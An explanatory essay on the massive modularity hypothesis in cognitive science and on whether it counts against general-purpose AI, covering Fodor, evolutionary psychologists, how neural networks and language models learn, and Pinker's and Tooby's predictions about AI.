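# Massive modularity as an argument against general-purpose AI

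## What is the massive modularity hypothesis?

The massive modularity hypothesis is the claim that the human mind, including the parts that reason and plan, consists largely or wholly of modules shaped by natural selection. A module, in the broadest sense, is a part of the mind that does one kind of job, such as recognising faces. The hypothesis is one answer to the old question of whether a single learning system can become good at everything or whether intelligence needs many purpose-built parts. Its best-known defenders are evolutionary psychologists, who explain mental abilities by the problems that human ancestors had to solve. Two of them, Steven Pinker and John Tooby, applied this answer to artificial intelligence (AI).

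### Fodor's modules

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor set the terms of the debate in his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. He divided the mind into input systems, which include language as well as perception, and central systems. Input systems turn raw signals from the eyes and ears into a description of the world, such as which objects are nearby or what sentence someone has just spoken. Central systems use those descriptions to work out what to believe and what to do. Fodor held that the input systems are modular and that the central systems are not.

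Fodor gave nine marks of a module, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009, revised July 2025) explains each of them. He considered encapsulation the most important. A system is encapsulated if it cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind. The usual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, a drawing of two lines of equal length. The line whose end-strokes splay outwards looks longer than the line whose end-strokes fold back over it. The lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them, because the visual system cannot use the knowledge that they are equal. Fodor thought encapsulation was useful because an animal that saw what it expected or wanted to see would not survive long.

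A module has eight other marks. It is domain-specific, working on one kind of problem, whereas a domain-general system works in the same way on any kind. It is innate, developing reliably without the child having to learn it from experience. Language is the standard example, since children everywhere reach single words at about 12 months and complex grammar at about 24. A module operates automatically, so an English speaker cannot hear spoken English as mere noise. It is fast, taking half a second or less. Its outputs are shallow, so it might deliver the concept of a dog but not that of a proton. Its inner steps are hidden from consciousness, it runs on dedicated brain circuitry, and it breaks down in characteristic ways, as when a brain injury destroys a person's ability to recognise faces and little else. Fodor counted a system as modular if it had most of the nine marks to an appreciable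 degree.

Even his main example, the Müller-Lyer illusion, turned out to be complicated. Segall, Campbell and Herskovits reported in 1966 that Western adults are more susceptible to it than adults elsewhere, and that hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari Desert hardly experience it. So what people see in the drawing seems to depend partly on what they grew up looking at. But an adult who has the illusion still can't think it away, so a process can be encapsulated without being innate.

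Fodor had a separate argument that central reasoning is not modular. When people decide what to believe, anything they know might be relevant; a fact about plants could in principle bear on a question in astronomy. The support for a belief also depends on how it fits with everything else the person believes, for instance on whether it keeps the person's beliefs as a whole simple. An encapsulated system can take neither into account, because it can use only its own small store of information. Fodor was gloomy about this conclusion because he thought cognitive scientists had no idea how to explain a process that draws on everything at once.

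### Extending modules to reasoning

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby approached the mind from biology. They started with adaptive problems, which are recurring problems whose solutions affected our ancestors' reproduction, such as finding food, choosing a mate and not getting cheated. They argued that natural selection would have favoured a specialised mechanism for each problem, and they compared the mind to a Swiss Army knife. A 1992 list of theirs, quoted in *Making sense of the modularity debate* (Egeland, 2024), includes modules for face recognition, tool use, emotion perception, child care and sexual attraction. Several of these lie well outside perception and language. *So How Does the Mind Work* (Pinker, 2005) similarly describes the mind as composed of faculties specialised for solving different adaptive problems.

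The name came from the French anthropologist and cognitive scientist Dan Sperber. In his 2001 chapter *In Defense of Massive Modularity*, he recalled that he had proposed "massive modularity" in 1994 as a deliberately extreme thesis. It held that the mind was modular all the way through, with modules of all sizes, some as small as a single concept. Even Tooby gently warned him against going too far.

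None of this could work with Fodor's modules, as most of the people who extended the idea acknowledged. The philosopher Peter Carruthers has the most developed version. His *The Mind is a System of Modules Shaped by Natural Selection* (2004) starts from the loosest everyday sense of the word, in which a tape deck is a module of a hi-fi system because it can work, or break, independently of the rest. In a book two years later, he dropped speed, shallow outputs, innateness, domain-specificity and encapsulation in Fodor's sense as requirements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he still requires that a module can fail on its own and that other systems cannot inspect its workings. Barrett and Kurzban's *Modularity in Cognition* (2006) bases the concept on functional specialisation, the fitting of a part to one function. In comments that appear in Why Evolution Is True's *Pinker weighs in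 on the evolutionary psychology is impossible paper* (2020), Pinker said he had always argued that "module" is a misleading metaphor, because specialised systems in the brain have to share information, much as the circulatory and digestive systems depend on each other.

Massive modularity also allows for learning. Carruthers insists that most evolved modules are learning systems. A desert ant acquires a new belief when it works out the distance and direction of a food source from its nest, using a mechanism that does nothing else. On his view, a child's language module learns the local vocabulary in the same sense. The disagreement is over whether one learning system does all this learning or many do.

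### Fodor's objection and two replies

In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor argued that the extension faced the problem he had identified in 1983. Each module applies fixed operations to limited information, but ordinary thinking responds to context, and no one can know in advance which part of the context will matter. He could not see how a collection of modules would manage that. He also argued that if the mind consists only of specialized modules, something has to examine each incoming perception and send it to the right one, and whatever does so must handle every kind of input.

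Barrett answers the routing puzzle by comparing modules to enzymes. Enzymes float in a common pool and bind only to molecules that fit them, without anything directing molecules to the right enzyme. Modules might similarly pick up suitable inputs from a shared workspace.

Sperber took on the harder problem of context. Suppose that I wake up, see a wet street and infer that it has rained. A simple module could do this with the rule "if the street is wet, it has rained". But if the council washes the street on the first of each month, and today is the first, a sensible person would drop the inference. Sperber suggested that this doesn't require a higher-level reasoner. On his account, many modules compete for limited mental resources at any moment. The date and the wet street together make the fact about street-washing more prominent, so the process that uses that fact wins. The system as a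 whole responds to context although none of its parts does. This shows that Fodor had not ruled out every possibility, but it doesn't show that minds work this way. Sperber himself conceded that not having been ruled out is no great commendation for a vague line of investigation.

Carruthers focused on people's ability to combine any concepts they like. Someone who can think about horses and about beliefs can also think about what horses believe. He proposed that the language faculty, itself a module, joins the outputs of the other modules into single sentences. His main evidence comes from experiments on disoriented animals and people. When experimenters show rats food in one corner of a rectangular box and then disorient them, the rats search that corner and the diagonally opposite one equally often. They use the shape of the box and ignore obvious cues such as a strongly scented wall.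 Children under about six do the same, even when one wall of the room is brightly coloured. Adults normally combine shape and colour, but they too use shape alone if they have to repeat a stream of speech while they search. Repeating a complex rhythm does not have this effect, which suggests that the speech task interferes by occupying language in particular and not just attention.

That is striking evidence for some link between language and the combining of information. I am less sure than Carruthers was about how far it supports massive modularity, because a faculty that accepts content from every other module and combines it freely does much of what Fodor assigned to central systems.

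### Four claims that travel together

The term "massive modularity" has come to cover at least four claims: that the mind has specialised parts, that these parts are innate, that there are very many of them, and that no general-purpose learning mechanism plays an important role in cognition. People who accept one of these claims often reject another.

Nearly everyone accepts that the mind has specialised parts. Fodor took it for granted that thinking involves many parts with different functions, and complained about colleagues who used the word "module" for something so uncontroversial. Barrett and Kurzban, like Pinker, instead treat this specialisation as central to modularity.

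Innateness is more disputed. Fodor considered the modules for perception and language innate, and Carruthers holds that genes guide the timetable on which evolved modules develop. But the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued in 1992 that modules could form gradually through practice, in which case a grandmaster's chess skill might be a module. Some defenders of massive modularity, including Tooby and Cosmides in a 2001 paper with Robert Kurzban, do not insist that modules are innately specified.

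Sperber proposes the most modules, since his are the size of single concepts, and Tooby and Cosmides's list is long and open-ended. Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, doubt that it means much to ask how many modules there are, because the count depends on how finely one describes their functions. For example, the digestive system is a mechanism with a function, but so are the small intestine and the tiny projections that line it.

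The claim that there is no general learner is the boldest of the four. Sperber comes closest to holding it without exceptions. Tooby and Cosmides argued that a learner with no built-in content could not solve the problems our ancestors faced, but according to Carruthers, they allowed in 2001 for a non-modular arena inside an otherwise modular mind. Carruthers argued that a general-purpose learner would lose out in evolution to a set of specialists, but he conceded that different modules may run the same learning procedure. For example, the system that learns words and the system that extracts the shapes of objects might both use Bayesian inference, a standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence. Fodor rejected the claim, at least for reasoning, because he held that the mind's central systems are domain-general.

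The claim that minds have specialised parts has little bearing on AI, because a program that learned everything it knows from data could end up with specialised parts too. The claims that these parts are innate and numerous are about human biology. Only the claim that the mind has no general learner bears directly on what engineers can build, and it counts against general-purpose AI only if whatever kept evolution from producing a powerful general learner would also stop engineers.

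### Is the debate a misunderstanding?

Pietraszewski and Wertz think that the two sides have talked past each other for decades. They distinguish three levels at which one can describe a mind. At the intentional level, one describes a person who sees, believes and decides. At the functional level, one describes only mechanisms that take in information and produce outputs. At the implementational level, one describes brain cells and chemistry. Vanilla ice cream can likewise be described by its taste, by the molecule responsible for the taste, or by the physics of the particles in that molecule. Looking for the taste in a drawing of the molecule would confuse two levels.

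On their reading, Fodor worked at the intentional level, where an encapsulated system is cut off from what the person knows. This presupposes a central place where all that knowledge comes together. Evolutionary psychologists work at the functional level, where no mechanism has access to everything and all mechanisms are equally encapsulated. If "module" just means an evolved mechanism with a function, massive modularity follows from Darwin's theory and is, in their phrase, "boringly axiomatic".

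Egeland replied that this describes only some of the participants. Most people on both sides, he argues, mean domain-specificity when they talk about modules, and that notion makes sense without any central person. Barrett and Kurzban themselves wrote that functional specialisation brings domain-specificity with it. So, in effect, do Pietraszewski and Wertz, who say that domain-general designs are inadequate to the problems organisms face. That is a substantial claim, and Darwin's theory does not entail it. To show what an entailment would look like, Egeland gives a simplified form of the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average value of a trait:

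change in average trait value = covariance of fitness and trait value ÷ average fitness

Biologists can derive further results from it, such as when selection favours helping relatives, but it does not determine how wide a range of problems a mental mechanism will handle.

I think Egeland is right about this. The charge of confusion fits much of the literature, but whether the human mind contains mechanisms that work across many domains is still a factual question, and we need observation to answer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia, in its 2025 revision, describes both positions without choosing between them. It is skeptical of massive modularity itself, saying that convincing general arguments for the hypothesis are hard to find and that brain-injury studies offer little support for modules in higher reasoning, though some such modules may exist.

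### What a neural network is and how it learns

Artificial neural networks now come closer to a general learner than any other machines. In 2004 Carruthers thought that large undivided networks had succeeded mostly at recognising patterns.

A neural network is a large mathematical function built from simple units, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed rule (replacing a negative total with zero, say) and passes the answer on. The weights start out random, so at first the outputs are useless. Training consists of showing the network an example, measuring how far its output is from the desired one, and calculating for every weight whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller. The training program then changes each weight a little:

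new weight = old weight − step size × rate at which the error changes with that weight

Training repeats this adjustment over an enormous number of examples. The training objective is the quantity that the adjustments are meant to improve, in this case by making the error smaller. Nobody writes rules for the task itself. With different examples, the same procedure can produce a network that labels photographs or one that translates French.

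A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text. They split the text into pieces, each a word or part of a word, and the network assigns a probability to every piece that might come next. The error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the piece that did come next. The error is about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1, about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5, and zero when *p* is 1. Developers usually then train the model further on chosen tasks, such as giving answers that people rate as helpful or solving mathematics problems that a program can check. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run the model.

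A general learner here means a single procedure that learns skills in many fields from data, without a separate program for each. It need not be a blank slate. A network's layout and training procedure make it more likely to learn some generalisations than the many others that fit the same examples. Researchers call the source of this tendency an inductive bias. Training can also leave different parts of a network doing different jobs. Such a network would have the functional specialisation on which Barrett and Kurzban base their idea of a module, even though neither natural selection nor a programmer had fitted those parts to their jobs.

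## Why did evolutionary psychologists think a general-purpose learner could not work?

In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence* (2002), Cosmides and Tooby distinguish two kinds of intelligence. Dedicated intelligence is the ability to solve a fixed set of problems, such as finding the way home or telling which foods are safe. Improvisational intelligence is the ability to solve new problems. They accept that humans have both, but reject the traditional explanation of improvisation, in which the mind starts out almost empty and learns everything through a few procedures that work the same way on any subject.

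### Why improvisation is a puzzle

A dedicated system can work very well within its range and fail just outside it. Human colour vision corrects for changes in daylight, so a banana looks yellow at sunset even though it reflects far more red light than yellow. The correction fails under the sodium lamps that light many car parks at night, where red, green and blue cars all look a muddy brown. Our ancestors never saw by sodium light, so natural selection could not have adapted colour vision to it.

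Hunting often takes improvisation. Some !Kung San hunters in southern Africa tip their arrows with poison from the larvae of one local beetle species. Humans can't have evolved a mechanism specifically for this, because most people have never lived near the beetle and many have never used arrows. The hunters have combined facts that are true only in their part of the world.

Cosmides and Tooby find the ability to improvise hard to explain. Natural selection builds a mechanism gradually, so the conditions that make it useful have to last for many generations and hold across most of the species' range. But improvising means exploiting temporary, local conditions. Cosmides and Tooby suspect that no one has fully explained how such an ability could evolve, and point out that only one lineage has evolved it in four billion years.

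Cosmides and Tooby tentatively answer that many dedicated systems together can do what none could do alone. A new situation may only be a new combination of familiar elements. Someone who can think of a man as a physical object, an animal, a son and a possible mate has more ways of dealing with him than someone with only one of those categories. The mind also has to keep track of where a piece of information applies. "The mushrooms here are edible" is useful to a person gathering food nearby, but it could kill someone who relies on it three miles away. Cosmides and Tooby call the machinery that keeps such information within its limits "scope syntax."

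Cosmides and Tooby accept general rules of reasoning, as long as specialised systems supply them with content and narrow down what they have to consider. Their argument is against a general learner that has to manage without such systems. They also admit that their definitions suit organisms better than machines, because natural selection settles what counts as a good design for an ant, while someone has to specify what a machine is for.

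### Different standards of success

Cosmides and Tooby describe an engineer who designs an artificial woman and gives her a good way of choosing food, based on taste, smell and digestion. If she has no other standard, she will choose a partner the same way, and might pick a goat's cheese pizza, which could not help her raise children. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that the mind needs at least one separate program for each area of life that has its own standard of success, and they think there may be hundreds or even thousands of these areas.

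Tooby and Cosmides argued in the early 1990s that a general-purpose learner couldn't learn the right standards for judging its choices. To learn from a mistake, it would need some way of telling that it had made one. The only thing that good choices of food, partners and routes have in common is that they help the learner's genes to spread. The learner can't observe how much a particular meal or friendship contributes to spreading its genes, so it can't use that contribution as a guide.

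This argument is convincing about animals' motives. Experience cannot teach a newborn animal what to pursue unless some things already attract it and others already hurt. But separate standards don't require separate learners. An animal could have built-in hunger, pain and disgust, and use a single learning procedure to discover which actions lead to each. The pizza example therefore supports innate motives much better than it supports separate mechanisms for reasoning about food and about partners.

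The first stage of training a language model is a more direct test, because it uses one standard for everything:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(word | preceding words)

*N* is the number of words in the training text, so *L* is the average error per word. With logarithms to base 2, error is measured in bits. Raising the probability assigned to the correct word from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the error on that word from 3.32 bits to 1 bit, whether the word is in a recipe, a proof or a love letter.

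The network has to learn different things to predict different kinds of text. Keeping track of where the pieces are helps it predict the next move in the written record of a chess game, and being able to translate helps it predict the English sentence that follows a French one. A network could memorise that "17 + 25 =" comes before "42", but there are far too many possible sums to memorise, so a network that develops a method of adding will do better on sums that were not in its training text. Nobody has to label which passages are chess and which are arithmetic.

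The skills also support each other. Keeping track of who did what to whom reduces the error on novels, court reports and football commentaries, so training on all three helps teach the network to do it. Early in training, the network reduces its error most by learning common patterns such as spelling and word order. Once it has learned these, more of the remaining error is in places where a good prediction depends on knowledge or reasoning. A single training objective can therefore teach many skills that nobody listed in advance.

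The separate standards still exist, though. People who write recipes know what tastes good, and mathematicians know what follows from what. Their judgements shape what they write, so the word that actually came next gives each example its own standard of success. An environment made of human writing can therefore provide a machine with definitions of success, although Cosmides and Tooby held that environments cannot provide them to organisms.

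Prediction is still an imperfect guide to what people want from a model. If most writers repeat a false belief, a network reduces its error by predicting that belief. Developers therefore train the model further with many separate rewards. Programs may check its answers to mathematics problems and test whether its code works, and people or other models may grade its advice. People choose all of these rewards and graders.

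The argument is partly right about this later training, since different tasks do need different standards and the learner doesn't find all of them for itself. But the same procedure can use all the rewards to adjust the same network, so having a separate standard for each task doesn't require a separate learner for each.

### Too many possibilities

A learner that knows what it wants still has to work out how to get it. Tooby and Cosmides asked how many courses of action a person has if they can do one of 100 things each minute. There are 10,000 possible sequences after two minutes, a trillion after six, and 100⁶⁰, or a 1 followed by 120 zeros, after an hour. Nearly all of them would be useless and many would be fatal. Computer scientists call this growth combinatorial explosion. Even 20 yes-or-no choices can be combined in 1,048,576 ways, and each further choice doubles the number.

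Learning has the same difficulty, because any set of observations fits an unlimited number of explanations. A child who hears an unfamiliar word could interpret it in countless ways. According to Cosmides and Tooby, infants can learn because they favour some hypotheses from the start. Babies of a few months expect solid objects to block each other, and they look surprised when one appears to pass through another. A baby who favoured no hypotheses would have no reason to be surprised.

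Tooby and Cosmides also argued, more abstractly, that specialists should do better because problems in a narrower class have more in common, so a mechanism for solving them can rely on more assumptions. A frog can catch insects with a simple bug detector because insects resemble each other in ways that animals in general do not. A method that worked for every conceivable problem could rely only on what is true in every conceivable world, which is next to nothing. Tooby and Cosmides counted logical deduction and Bayes's rule among such methods, which apply to any subject because they contain no information specific to one.

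The artificial intelligence of the time seemed to support this. Researchers had to build in a great deal of knowledge about blocks just to get a program to move a few of them around. Tooby and Cosmides thought the need for such knowledge was a matter of logic and would reappear in every new technology, including neural networks.

A neural network, however, can be trained without trying every combination. Suppose each of the 20 yes-or-no choices becomes a dial that can be set anywhere between no and yes. In each round, the training program makes one calculation per dial to find the better direction, then turns all 20 a little. A thousand rounds take 20,000 calculations. With 40 choices, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations, but a thousand rounds take only 40,000 calculations. A larger network may also need more rounds, but the work does not double with each added dial.

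Gradual adjustment works only when a partly correct setting produces a smaller error than a completely wrong one. It would be no better than guessing on a combination lock, which stays shut whether one digit is wrong or all of them are. The method also does not guarantee the best possible result. It suits text well because a network that has learned a little grammar predicts better than one that has learned none.

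Natural selection works on a similar principle. Cosmides and Tooby describe it as a feedback process that keeps chance improvements and, over many generations, produces designs that would otherwise be extremely improbable. It has no built-in knowledge of eyes or grammar, and it doesn't test every possible set of genes. If such a process could produce the human mind, the number of alternatives alone can't make a general learner impossible.

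A better objection is that a general-purpose learner would take too long to learn. Selection had billions of years, but a young animal has to learn quickly enough to survive, which is a good reason to expect animals to start life with strong expectations about the world. This objection applies less to AI, because engineers can train a learner on vastly more text than any child hears, and mistakes during training only cost them money.

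A learner still needs some built-in preference, or inductive bias. If it treated every explanation of its data as equally likely, it would have no reason to predict one thing rather than another. The no-free-lunch theorems are a related mathematical result. But every network has some inductive bias, so the strictly logical version of the argument applies only to a learner that has none. A learner can have a strong inductive bias without containing separate knowledge of blocks, faces and snakes.

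### Finding what is relevant

A mind that already has plenty of knowledge must also find the part that matters. Wheeler and Atkinson, in *Domains, Brains and Evolution*, consider this problem the core of the argument from combinatorial explosion. Philosophers call it the frame problem. In Fodor's version, it is the problem of deciding which beliefs to reconsider when new information arrives. If a friend breaks her leg, that affects Saturday's hike and perhaps who will walk her dog, but not the capital of Peru. People see this at once, without checking everything they know.

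A programmer could add rules for deciding what is relevant, but the program would then have to decide which of those rules were relevant. Wheeler and Atkinson cite a more basic difficulty, raised by the philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson. A system can't judge whether a piece of information matters until it has retrieved it, but if it has to retrieve everything first, the judgement comes too late to save any work.

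Fodor used the problem against massive modularity, but evolutionary psychologists used it against general-purpose reasoning. They argued that if each mechanism can reach only a small store of information, it has much less to search. Wheeler and Atkinson point out that this helps general mechanisms just as much. Their example is Shakey, an early robot that moved blocks between rooms. Its planning system used general logical rules but had information only about its own small world. Shakey could cope because its designers had settled in advance what might be relevant. The example shows that restricting information helps, but it doesn't show that the mechanism using the information must be specialised too.

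Language models handle relevance differently. Most of them use a design called the transformer, in which the network calculates a score for each earlier word in the text, according to how useful that word is likely to be at the current point. It then turns the scores into weights:

weight on a word = *e*^(its score) ÷ sum of *e*^(score) over all the words

If three words have scores of 3, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The word with the highest score has by far the most influence on what the network does next, though the others still have some. The network repeats this many times with different sets of scores.

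Training adjusts the scoring along with the rest of the network, because attending to the right words improves prediction. Programmers don't write the scoring rules, and the network doesn't need an endless series of rules about which rule to use, because one fixed calculation produces the scores. The network must compare each word with all the earlier ones, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. That can take a lot of computation, but far less than the explosion that Tooby and Cosmides described. The network also doesn't need a separate search for knowledge from training, because that knowledge is in the weights that produce every prediction.

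It is less clear whether this solves Fodor's problem. A model can give weight to an irrelevant remark or too little weight to a relevant one, and nothing in the calculation prevents this. All of a network's training can influence each of its predictions, but this may not amount to judging its beliefs as a whole, as Fodor thought people do. Transformers do show that a system can pick out relevant information in a great many ordinary cases without a separate module for each subject. The difficulty Horgan and Tienson describe is most serious for a program that stores its beliefs as a list of sentences and has to search the list.

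### What one lifetime cannot teach

Some useful facts are invisible to any one individual. Samuels (1998), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, quotes Cosmides and Tooby's example of how much to help a relative. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that natural selection favours helping when

*C* < *r* × *B*

where *C* is the cost to the helper's own reproduction, *B* is the benefit to the relative's reproduction, and *r* measures how closely the two are related. For full siblings, *r* is one half. A sacrifice that costs a woman one child is therefore favoured by selection only if it allows her sister to have more than two extra children.

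A hunter-gatherer could not have learned from her own experience how much to help her sister. Neither her sister's appearance nor anything that happened afterwards would show her the right amount. But over thousands of generations, people whose feelings led them to give roughly the right amount of help left more copies of their genes. Selection can therefore fit behaviour to a pattern that no individual notices. Tooby and Cosmides made the same point about the lack of sexual interest between people who grew up together.

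This argument is very strong for an animal that learns only from its own life. It applies less to humans, because they learn from each other and keep records. No smoker could have discovered from his own case that smoking causes lung cancer, but researchers established it by comparing large numbers of people. A machine trained on such records is not limited to one lifetime's experience. It can learn Hamilton's rule from a biology textbook, and it might learn from thousands of wills how people divide their property among relatives, even if nobody has stated the pattern.

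A machine can't learn a pattern that has left no trace in the records, however long it trains on them. Because it doesn't reproduce, it also doesn't need the facts that helped our ancestors do so, unless its work involves predicting or advising people. So this argument gives a good reason to expect innate knowledge in animals, but hardly any reason to think a machine must have it.

### Samuels's library

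Samuels offered a more general reply, which he called the library model of cognition. Even if people start life knowing a great deal about objects, plants and other minds, a general reasoning process might draw on that knowledge as if it were a library. The mind would then contain specialised information but few specialised reasoners. The model allows for modules in vision and language, so it differs from massive modularity only in its account of thought.

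The model depends on the difference between a body of knowledge and a mechanism that uses it. "Solid objects block each other" is a piece of knowledge, which can be true or false and does nothing until a mechanism uses it. One reasoning mechanism could draw on knowledge of physics at one moment and psychology at the next, much as the same computer can run a word processor and Tetris.

On this view, each of Cosmides and Tooby's arguments proves less than they wanted. A general process could have innate information about what counts as success with food or with a mate, and an innate version of Hamilton's rule. Innate knowledge could also reduce the number of possibilities it had to consider. Samuels says the arguments count against a mind with nothing innate in it, but that isn't the only alternative to a mind full of modules. Cosmides and Tooby came close to granting this when they wrote that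 a program might contain the standards for a choice as a database.

Samuels discusses an experiment that might tell the two pictures apart, which tests whether people understand that others can have false beliefs. Sally puts a marble in one place and leaves, and Anne moves it. The experimenter asks where Sally will look for it. Most four-year-olds answer correctly, but most three-year-olds do not. In the studies that Samuels cites, autistic adolescents and adults often had difficulty even when their IQs were in the normal range. People with Williams syndrome, a condition that severely impairs spatial skills, usually passed despite IQs in the 50s and 60s.

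Cosmides and Tooby use findings like these as evidence for a module that deals with other people's minds, but a general reasoner with a damaged store of knowledge about minds would produce the same pattern. Carruthers objected that teaching should then cure autism by supplying the missing knowledge. Samuels replied that damage to the part of the brain that stores such knowledge would prevent a person from keeping it. People with Williams syndrome also fail harder tests of the same understanding, which suggests that general ability plays some part. Samuels concluded that the evidence favoured neither side. His alternative explanation fits the results he describes, but it is rather easy to adapt, because almost any selective loss of ability could be put down to missing information.

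A trained language model resembles the library model in using one general process with knowledge of many subjects, except that it acquires the knowledge through training. The comparison is loose, because the same weights are responsible for both the network's knowledge and its reasoning. But Samuels's distinction between specialised knowledge and specialised mechanisms still matters for what engineers can build. An engineer can accept that a useful system needs a great deal of specialised knowledge without having to design specialised mechanisms.

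### What counts as a domain?

Both sides of the dispute assume that we can tell where one domain ends and another begins. Wheeler and Atkinson found that a widely used description of a domain treated at least five different things as one, including the information a mechanism receives, the mechanism itself and the problem it solves. They recommend defining a domain as an adaptive problem, or as a set of suitably related ones. On that definition, domain specificity is a matter of degree. For example, a desktop computer is more general than a pocket calculator, which is more general than an abacus.

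It is unclear when problems are "suitably related". Finding a mate might be one problem or several, such as attracting a partner, judging the partner's health and avoiding close relatives. A mechanism that dealt with all of these would be specialised if finding a mate is one problem, but fairly general if it is several. Wheeler and Atkinson suggest that several related pressures acting at once might produce relatively general mechanisms, and that there may often be no firm line between specific and general. That makes it harder to claim that natural selection must always favour specialised mechanisms.

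They also say that any theory of the evolved mind must meet two demands. The proposed mind must have been able to solve our ancestors' problems, and it must have solved them better than any rival design present at the time. They think that general mechanisms with specialised knowledge might meet the first demand but would probably lose to faster, more efficient specialised ones. Lundie (2017), in *Darwinian Domain-Generality*, is more optimistic about general mechanisms. He argues that pressures from the outside world, such as predators, favour specialised systems, while pressures within the organism favour a general system at the centre. His case relies on studies of how brain networks are connected.

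Whichever of them is right about brains, a machine doesn't have to outcompete rivals under natural selection. A general learner that is slow to train and uses a lot of electricity may still be worth building if it does the work. Engineers may prefer a specialised program for some jobs, as they do for adding up a column of figures, but a preference based on cost and reliability doesn't show that a general learner would fail.

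### Skills that people inherit through culture

Samuels accepted that much of the mind's specialised content might be innate. The British psychologist Cecilia Heyes gives culture a much larger role. In her 2018 book *Cognitive Gadgets*, she argues that people acquire some of their most distinctive mental mechanisms from other people, including those for imitation, language and understanding other minds. She compares these mechanisms to reading, a specialised skill that nobody is born with. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for natural selection to have produced a reading module. Yet skilled readers have a brain region that responds strongly to written words, and damage there can destroy the ability to read while leaving speech intact.

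Heyes thinks babies inherit a tendency to pay attention to faces and voices, a tolerant temperament, and unusually powerful general abilities to learn, remember and control their attention. Social life then builds the specialised mechanisms on this foundation.

Tooby and Cosmides objected to explanations of this sort because, if people get useful knowledge by copying others, someone must have discovered it first. Heyes answers that culture can itself undergo selection. People try variations, the more successful ones get copied more often, and a skill can improve over generations without anyone understanding why it works. This is well established for tools and crafts. It is more controversial for understanding other minds, because some experiments suggest that infants have expectations about other people's beliefs long before anyone could have taught them. Psychologists disagree about how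 to interpret those results and how reliably they can be repeated.

Heyes's account is about people, and whether it is right about them makes no difference to machines. But it identifies a source of knowledge that Tooby and Cosmides left out. They reasoned that a system needs something before it can learn about the world, and that the world can't supply it, so it must come from natural selection in an organism and from a programmer in a computer. A language model does need something to start with, which its designers provide in the layout of the network and the training procedure. But most of what it then learns about chess, cooking or grief comes from what people have written.

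## What did Pinker and Tooby predict about artificial intelligence?

Pinker and Tooby both regarded thought as a kind of information processing, so they accepted that a machine could in principle do whatever a brain does. In popular books, short essays and interviews over about thirty years, they predicted which kinds of machine would succeed, how soon, and whether anyone would have a reason to build one with the full range of human abilities.

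### Dishes, gardens and common sense

In *The Language Instinct* (1994), Pinker wrote that the main lesson of 35 years of AI research was that the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard. A four-year-old can recognise a face, lift a pencil, walk across a room and answer a question, and Pinker counted these among the hardest engineering problems ever attempted. He therefore expected intelligent machines to threaten the jobs of stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members first, and those of gardeners, receptionists and cooks to be safe for decades.

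The roboticist Hans Moravec had already noticed this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, and explained it by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. Engineers who want a robot to see and move therefore have to reinvent a great deal that natural selection took that long to build. They can't learn how it works by asking people, because people aren't aware of the steps their own brains carry out.

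Pinker's examples don't all depend on the same abilities, though. A machine needs a body to lift a pencil but only language and knowledge to answer a question. It might learn to answer a receptionist's phone long before it could prune a rose bush, so the forecast could be right about gardeners and wrong about receptionists.

*How the Mind Works* (1997) opens by asking why there are so many robots in fiction and none in real life. Pinker said he would pay a lot for a robot that could put away the dishes or run simple errands, but he did not expect to get the chance in the twentieth century and thought he probably would not in the twenty-first. Taken literally, this means there would probably be no household robot before 2100. It is one of the few dated forecasts in the record.

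Pinker then used the imaginary robot to show how many separate problems a mind has to solve, including seeing, moving, reasoning and having motives. Common sense was among the hardest. He argued that a machine would need a set of core truths and rules for working out what follows from them, and that storing trillions of facts in it would not work. His account of the human mind was now also advice to engineers, which the developers of language models later ignored.

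### "Never, ever"

Pinker made his bluntest prediction in the June 2008 issue of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, which was about the technological singularity. Zorpette and Horgan (2008), in *The Singularity*, describe it as beginning shortly after engineers build the first computer with greater-than-human intelligence. That computer would produce a smarter one, which would produce a still smarter one, with each generation taking days or weeks instead of years.

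The magazine asked well-known scientists and technologists when they expected a singularity to happen. Pinker answered "Never, ever." He expected Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years, to hold for another ten years. He saw "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity" and pointed out that being able to picture a future doesn't make it likely, or even possible. As a child he had heard about domed cities, jet-pack commuting, underwater cities, mile-high buildings and nuclear-powered cars, and none of them had arrived. He concluded that sheer processing power "is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems".

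In this entry, Pinker made a general point about failed prophecies and another about raw compute, without mentioning modules or evolution. Someone with no opinion about how the mind is organised could accept both points. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who later argued against Pinker, used to say much the same thing about compute. In a comment reproduced in New Savanna's *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022), he recalled telling people that computing cycles weren't "magical pixie dust" and that learning how to use them might take centuries or millennia of research. He admitted that he had "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution", meaning the success of large neural networks. His mistake did not come from evolutionary psychology. If extra compute has achieved more than Pinker expected in 2008, that counts against an assumption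 that many people shared, and only indirectly against massive modularity.

Others in the same issue were sceptical too. Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, doubted that a singularity would happen for a long time, if at all. Douglas Hofstadter, a pioneer of computer models of thought, doubted that it would come in the next couple of centuries. The computer designer Jeff Hawkins also said "never" to a singularity in the sense of runaway growth in intelligence, but he expected people to build machines more intelligent than humans, and thought it might happen quickly. So a person can reject the singularity without rejecting general-purpose AI. Pinker doubted both, but he explained why only in his other work.

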